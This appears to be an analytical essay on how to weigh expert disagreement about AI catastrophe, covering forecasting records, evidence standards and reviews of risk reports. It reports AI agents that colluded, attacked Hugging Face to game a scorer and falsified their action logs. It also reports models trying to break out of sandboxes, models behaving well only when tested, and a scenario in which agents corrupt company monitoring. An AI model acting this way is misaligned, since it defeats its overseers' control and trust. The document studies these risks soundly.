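The survey's best-known finding concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess both have a reason to stay in operation, since neither can succeed once switched off. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of the concept. But in the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well and about 16% knew a little,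 so at least 37% had heard of it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

Respondents who knew less about these concepts also worried less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those who knew the concept expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of those who did not. The familiar group had at most about two dozen people, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Field concludes that unfamiliarity and low concern are strongly linked, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which, when squared, means that familiarity accounts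 for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they are unfamiliar with the research on it. The disagreement over whether an AI system can always be turned off fits this explanation, because that research contains a direct objection to the idea that it can. An expert who has never come across the objection cannot have rejected it for good reasons.

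The causation could also run the other way, with people who already worry about AI choosing to study its dangers. Imagine 1,000 machine-learning researchers, of whom 100 think AI is very dangerous. If half of those 100 take up safety research but only 1% of the other 900 do, 50 of the 59 safety researchers will be worried. All 59 will soon know the field's vocabulary. A survey would then find that familiarity and concern go together, even though learning about the field had changed nobody's mind.

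Field's data do not show which of the two readings is right. The average ratings for safety researchers are all whole multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, most of whom belonged to the same fellowship. These people knew the concepts and rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so they could account for much of the correlation by themselves. Measuring the correlation among the academics alone would be a better test. The survey also measured knowledge of terms more directly than knowledge of ideas. Although most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

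One part of the survey tested whether new information changes minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three of which were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, the warnings should have had more effect. However, the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

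The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that alarm comes from ignorance of how the systems work. Both arguments suggest that an expert's opinion should count for less on any point where she does not know the main argument against her, whatever the reason.

### Selection, money and shared friends

The kind of selection in the example above affects every group that gives opinions on AI risk. People who expect AI to do great good are more likely to join the companies that build it, and people who find talk of extinction absurd are unlikely to spend years studying it. Selection also affects who answers a survey, as Field acknowledges. But selection does not show that the resulting opinion is wrong. Most cancer researchers thought cancer was serious before they trained, and they were right. Still, the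 majority opinion in a self-selected group is better evidence about who joined than about the danger. The opinions of people who entered a field for another reason and later changed their minds are more informative.

Financial interests are just as widespread. Employees of AI companies often own shares that would lose value if a government halted development. Company leaders gain when investors believe the technology will soon transform the world, but claiming this also invites regulation, so the direction of the bias is not always obvious. Safety organisations depend on donors who think the risk is serious, so many would struggle to raise money if they concluded it was negligible. Academics whose grants fund work on present-day harms have reason to resent attention to distant ones.

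Forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment, for example, sells forecasts by superforecasters, and its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, written in the spring of 2026, argued that they still clearly beat AI forecasters, whose best entrant had an error about 50% larger on questions taken from prediction markets. By July the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded that AI systems had reached parity on an evolving set of questions, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment's commercial interest is a reason to check its claim, and readers can do so here because each forecast has a score.

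Funders can also influence which questions get asked. Hadshar discloses that the Institute left engineered pathogens out of its main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and that it asked about them later in a separate survey. The concern was respectable, but the omission meant that participants did not debate this risk as they did the others.

People in the same social circle tend to agree, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation. The tournament scored part of its long-range forecasting by how well participants predicted one another's answers. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which may explain their higher score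 even if they have no greater insight into the future. AI safety researchers also share fellowships, employers and online forums, so two who learned an argument at the same seminar should not count as two independent sources for it.

Every group has some of these biases, so none of them is a reason to dismiss a group altogether. It is more practical to ask what an expert would lose by changing her mind, and to give extra weight to what she reports when it goes against her interests. The best check on biased judgement, however, is a record of predictions that other people have scored.

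### How forecasters did on the tournament's settled questions

The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. On these, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

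The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, gives the forecaster a penalty of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability she gave the event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A penalty of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' penalty is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the specialists' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. The table gives the penalties for the other three AI benchmarks the Institute discusses, treating the result AI achieved on each as a single event.

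| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' penalty | Specialists' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
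| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by exaggerating. If she believes the chance is *p* but reports *f*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. But the score can give similar penalties to small probabilities that differ several-fold. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' penalty was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, although the specialists had given the result almost four times the probability. Judging by that question alone, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the specialists by about 79 to 21.

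All four results depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so a single mistake about that pace could have caused every miss. Multiplying the ratios for all four would therefore give odds that are far too strong, about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour.

The climate questions raise a further doubt about the specialists' lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. On both questions the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters and made the larger error. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which looks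 like insight only when the technology advances quickly.

Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and specialists did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

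### The record since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey panel, LEAP, provides a newer set of forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel started with 339 specialists from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Most of its questions concern later years, but some early results are available.

In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score that any AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. A reader of that post cautioned that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five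 correct answers, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

The panel did little better at predicting METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The starting figure had been 1.5 hours, so one model accounted for most of the growth that the panel expected over more than eight months.

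Over nine months, superforecasters raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI progress in 2022, but these newer forecasts suggest that this is not always the case.

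In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own two clear misses were also underestimates. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd says mathematicians have not formally validated the result.

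Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders depends on how he scores them. He finds that events they promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, applies strict deadlines to a few prominent predictions and counts only one of five settled ones as correct. The misses include claims by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about 2025. A prediction that comes true eight months late fails under the website's method but is nearly right under Todd's. The website also selects what it calls the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be a fair sample of anyone's judgement.

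People who worry most about AI have sometimes expected it to advance faster than it did. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. They deserve some credit for the method as well as the result, because another way of averaging would have given a more flattering figure. But the scenario underestimated earnings. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

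The same split appears in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a forecaster who registered predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025. The forecaster was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were still right that it would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Skill at predicting test scores does not necessarily extend to predicting how people will use AI systems.

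### Why near-term accuracy is weak evidence about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Nobody can currently cite the tournament's best short-range forecasters as evidence that the long-range risk is high or low. Short-range accuracy may still be relevant, because a score from 38 questions, several of which depend on the same trends, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise can hide a real relationship.

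Superforecasters have also shown their skill over periods much shorter than the 70-plus years until 2100. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could tell, 300 days ahead, what would happen from what would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, Hindustan Times reports. Hadshar sees only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long periods or to unprecedented events. An analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*.

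AI forecasters are another example of skill that does not fully transfer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Estimates of AI catastrophe involve many such conditions because they depend on what developers and governments do first.

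A poor record of forecasting AI progress should still change some risk estimates, because the risk depends partly on how fast AI progresses. The expert in the earlier example put the risk by 2100 at 3.6% because she gave rapid progress a 20% chance. If her misses on benchmarks persuade her to double that chance, her estimate rises to 5.2%. Those misses are no reason to change her figures for the risk under slow progress (2%) and rapid progress (10%), which depend on whether people can control the systems and how institutions would respond. Similarly, a critic who thinks rapid progress would be harmless could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

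When an event doesn't happen, scoring barely distinguishes between forecasters who gave it different small probabilities. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Their respective penalties will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he doesn't. The second difference is so small that it would barely affect anyone's ranking. Estimates of catastrophe are often in the same low range, so scores would clearly separate them only if the catastrophe happened.

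## Setting a standard for the evidence

Forecasters' scores are little help in judging who is right about catastrophe, so anyone judging the risk also has to weigh the evidence that experts cite. All of that evidence is indirect, and experts often disagree because they give different weight to the same test result or incident.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A capability test measures what an AI system can do. One success proves an ability, provided that the system did not remember the answer. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test problems or their solutions during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.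 Astra again did much better than an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because better instructions or more computing time might have turned it into a success.

Behavioural tests examine what a system does when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with an opportunity to break into the surrounding security system instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained it to respect such restrictions. Cotra warns that when companies report good results on such tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

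An incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible outside a planned test. But serious incidents are rare, their circumstances are often unusual, and outsiders may learn only what a company chooses to disclose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

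Trends can suggest when AI will gain an ability no system has yet, but only if whatever drove past progress continues. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

Theoretical arguments can cover systems that nobody has built. The argument for instrumental convergence, for example, applies to any agent that plans towards a goal. Such an argument shows what follows from its premises, but not whether those premises are true. Its conclusion may also depend on a quantity that theory doesn't supply. In a note published by METR (2026), a lead author on its time-horizon study sees a good argument that growth in the time horizon will eventually speed up, because AGI would have an infinite one. But there is little data on how sharply. In the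 AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Theory can still guide the search for better evidence. Casper and colleagues cite early research on the ozone layer, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look for it.

### Must someone show danger, or safety?

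The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI had inconclusive evidence about Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

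On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this threshold. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. A rule that required proof of danger might have left weaker controls in place for those 25 days.

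Other developers have reasoned the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A developer in this position can err by restricting a model that is not dangerous (a false alarm) or by failing to restrict one that is (a miss). OpenAI acknowledges that its precautions with Astra delayed parts of the release and will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people who repair security flaws. A miss could let criminals use the model to break into well-protected systems, or let the model do so by itself.

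How much evidence to demand before taking precautions depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of *C*, a miss causes a loss of *L*, and the probability of danger is *p*. If the precautions would work, the expected loss from taking them is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected loss from doing nothing is *pL*. Taking precautions is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 1%. Someone who insists on 95% certainty before acting is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, which few people would defend if the miss were a catastrophe.

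OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" does not specify a probability. It would be true of a model with a 1% chance of being over the threshold and of one with a 60% chance. Taken literally, it applies to almost any capable model, since no finite set of tests can exclude every possibility. Someone has to judge when the possibility is serious enough to act on, and OpenAI says it relied on expert assessments as well as test results.

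Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it also needed an argument that releasing the model was safe. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard it had written itself. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The argument for release therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, such as software that detects and stops misuse.

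### Why a passed test may prove little

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an opinion. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and suppose safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time and unsafe models pass it 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 would be safe, and 855 of those would pass. Of the 100 unsafe models, 30 would pass. If the model passes, the evaluator should lower the estimated chance that it is unsafe from 10% to 30 in 885, or about 3.4%.

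If a share *u* of unsafe models pass, a model that passes has a probability of 0.10*u* / (0.10*u* + 0.90 × 0.95) of being unsafe. This probability depends heavily on *u*.

| Unsafe models that pass | Chance that the model is unsafe after a pass | Chance that the model is unsafe after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 62.5% | 6.8% | 45% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result. For a pass, it is the probability of passing if the model is safe divided by the probability of passing if it is unsafe. It falls from 3.2 in the top row to 1.5 in the middle row and 1 in the bottom row, where the test cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In the top two rows, a failure changes the estimate far more than a pass does, because safe models rarely fail.

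Some models can recognise a test, so an unsafe one may behave well only while someone is testing it. An evaluator might think it equally likely that unsafe models pass 30% of the time or 95% of the time. She should use the average, 62.5%, which gives the middle row. She cannot remove the remaining doubt by repeating the test. A long run of passes would rule out an unsafe model that passes 30% of the time, but one that passes 95% of the time would pass as often as a safe model. She initially gave that possibility 5% and a safe model 90%, so her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe can never fall below 5/95, or 5.3%. To get lower, she needs a different test, on which those two models would behave differently.

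The largest practical difficulty is that nobody knows *u* for a real test of dangerous behaviour, because measuring it would require a good sample of models already known to be unsafe. Researchers can train unsafe models deliberately, but those may behave differently from models that become unsafe by accident. Two evaluators can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same passing result.

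### Acting before the evidence is firm

Governments deciding whether to regulate face the same problem, known as the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to AI systems gaining abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Their report, produced with the help of over 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations. More evidence may not settle the disagreement, since the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that experts also interpret existing evidence differently.

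Many politicians and researchers want firm evidence before governments impose strict rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier AI, he said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In an open letter against the same bill, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who also reject numerical estimates of the risk, argue that policymakers should not act on speculation. These positions are reasonable because a rule based on a wrong guess can burden useful work, miss the real danger and prove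 hard to repeal.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Researchers mostly study harms that are easy to measure or have already happened, and companies choose what to disclose. The paper gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, but nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

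Casper and colleagues also show that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024, did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had commercial ties. These are good reasons to check such demands carefully, but an interested party can still be right. The historical comparison is also selective, because the alarms about tobacco, acid rain and the ozone layer were all justified, and a fair test would include alarms that proved false.

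The paper's most useful contribution is its distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient, for example, is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, requiring independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

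Opponents could object that the paperwork is burdensome and that disclosure may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the disclosed evidence persuaded policymakers. The first reply is weaker than the second because, although registering a model takes little effort, independent assessment requires specialists who are already short of time, as SecureBio's four days with Astra showed.

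The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article required strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and it too called for a registry and incident reporting, though it did not specify what regulators should do about them. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, is mostly a process rule. Process rules don't determine whether a company should release a particular model, so someone still has to choose a burden of proof for that decision.

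### How much METR's time horizon can support

METR's time horizon is the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, and its trend is among the most widely cited in AI. METR originally calculated it by fitting a curve to each model's results on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take humans between one second and 30 hours. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the result about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity.

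Witkin objects first that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores them, they involve no other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR rated how "messy" its tasks were, and in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also found signs of contamination. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that supply most of the graph's data, and 11 of those contained tasks with publicly available solutions.

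Witkin's main complaint concerns the human completion times. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task, by engineers it recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, so slower work earned more. But it also paid a bonus for success and a larger one for finishing fastest, which was worth the full hourly rate for the average time on the task. An engineer with a chance of finishing fastest would therefore lose far more money by working slowly than she could gain. Engineers with no such chance still had a reason to work slowly, so the bias may exist, but it is probably smaller than Witkin implies.

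In a January 2026 note, METR responds to criticisms of this kind without naming Witkin, and concedes a good deal. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, a difference of three and a half doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, someone who extrapolated from that model alone would have a range of about two years for the date of any later milestone. METR adds that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Users also cannot safely delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon, because some work requires success rates of 98% or more.

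The author still defends the long-run rate of growth, because many errors barely affect it. If the engineers had all taken twice as long as they should, every time horizon would be twice its true value, but the doubling time would be the same. A bias that grew with task length would change the doubling time, but the effect could still be small. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the bias rose from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, it would add one spurious doubling and make progress look only 8% faster than it was.

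Claims about recent acceleration rest on much less data. According to *How to game the METR plot*, frontier progress in 2025 was between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. That range covers only two doublings, so a factor-of-two error within it could account for half of the apparent progress. METR acknowledges in its note that most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more as models outgrew the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' results by up to 20%.

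A reader commenting on Witkin's article in Transformer argued that the graph clearly contains some information, so it should change one's views at least a little. Witkin replied that it should change only the views of people who still doubt that AI is improving at software engineering. He thinks the graph's errors are too large for anyone to tell from it how fast AI is improving. Similar trends on other benchmarks do not reassure him, because many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them.

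Zero is too strong a judgement of the long-run trend, since even large errors in the human completion times could not produce a rise from seconds to hours. It is nearly right for small differences between recent models, which METR's author also tells readers to ignore. Witkin's point about training is harder to answer, because measured progress could outpace progress on other work if companies increasingly train on tasks that a computer can score. The METR note also says that benchmark designers struggle to avoid this. Even a perfect time horizon would measure only the capabilities of AI systems, not how they would behave.

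### One incident, several conclusions

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and some were given impossible tasks by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they improvised. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the automatic scorer, to trick it into giving them a pass. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

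Observers drew very different conclusions. "Was this really running amok? No," the cybersecurity academic Alan Woodward told Scientific American. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that security researchers found the attack loud and its techniques old, and thought someone should have stopped it. A commentator for WeLiveSecurity blamed people for failing to control the agents. OpenAI says its later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the incident as a reason to strengthen safeguards during training.

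Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is much more alarmed. She compares the incident with typical cheating six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. Relative to that, she writes, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She later explained that within about six months, she expects agents to be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. If that happened, they might corrupt the company's monitoring and its newer models, and slowly gain control as people handed over more of the work.

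Some of these conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. The attack could have been crude, preventable and a sign of worse to come all at once. Some of the conclusions also came before the investigation was complete. Scientific American mistakenly described the attacker as a single agent, and Cotra says she too at first misunderstood the incident's scale and the agents' goals.

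The remaining disagreement is about motive, and people can disagree about it widely even if they accept every fact in the investigators' report. Suppose two people each give a 10% chance to the hypothesis that agents like these would take an opportunity to gain lasting control. Both think the attack had a 50% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true. One thinks it had a 40% chance even if the hypothesis is false, since agents with impossible tasks will try anything to get a pass, so her estimate for the hypothesis rises only to 12%. The other thinks the attack would be very surprising from agents that care only about a score and gives it a 5% chance in that case, so his estimate rises to 53%.

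The evidence on motive favours the first of them. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that explained why they wanted to alter records always mentioned the scorer, never human readers. This fits Mallen's statement to NPR that current systems do not seem to game tasks for long-term goals. Cotra's comparison also has few data points, and the unusual setup may explain part of the change since the earlier cheating.

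But a narrow motive is only partly reassuring. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this, and it implies that an agent can cause serious damage without wanting power.

Better evidence could narrow the gap between the two estimates. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site at OpenAI, and their brief excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's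 planned remedies. They could establish in detail what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI's training had produced this behaviour.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Cotra argues that outside evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thinks anyone who reads the Hugging Face report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

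She expects three benefits. AI companies would learn in detail what their competitors do about safety, which they need to know before they can agree on common standards. Legal and social barriers make it difficult for them to share this privately, so they learn about one another's work mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast development, could also help set the standards. Other experts could tell which evaluators are competent, so a company would find it harder to hire a friendly one and publish only a favourable verdict.

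Publication has drawbacks, some of which Cotra acknowledges. Preparing evidence takes time that evaluators could spend on other investigations, and companies will insist on redactions to protect trade secrets. The Hugging Face investigators described their methods but did not release their code or the instructions they gave the AI models that helped analyse the transcripts.

Published tests can also lose their value. Contamination may already have made ExploitBench and METR's tasks less useful. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and used it to work out, partly wrongly, how the scorer would check their answers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping some test questions secret while still publishing results and transcripts, but outsiders then have less to check.

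Companies have another reason to resist, because a written record of a danger can be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms about engineers who report design flaws by email. If only the more open companies published such evidence, they would take on a legal risk that their rivals avoided, and some might respond by writing less down. This is a strong argument for requiring all companies to publish.

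The dispute over the time horizon shows that outsiders can check an evaluator's work when the evidence is published. METR had released its task data and described how it recruited and paid its engineers. Witkin used that material to look for contamination and biased human times, and *How to game the METR plot* used it to count the 14 tasks behind a year of apparent progress.

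## How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Evaluators can publish their evidence, as Cotra wants, only if the developer lets them. Under that constraint, METR published reviews of five Anthropic arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. Each argument concluded that some catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low or very low, and METR agreed with the conclusion every time.

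Large differences remain despite that agreement, because a reviewer has to determine separately whether the conclusion is right, whether the developer's argument supports it, and whether outsiders can check the evidence. A developer can reach the right conclusion through a bad argument, or make a good argument that relies on data it will not release.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument | What outsiders can check |
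|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk | Agrees | Mostly sound | Most of the report, since the redactions were small |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible risk | Agrees | Several weak steps | The redacted public version |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agrees | Inadequate | Little, since key data are private |
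| October 2026: misalignment | Low risk | Agrees | Questions the method | The redacted public version |
| November 2026: automated research | Low risk | Agrees, but thinks models may have crossed a warning threshold | Public report understates the acceleration | The public report, but not the private one that METR read |

### The pilot review and METR's method

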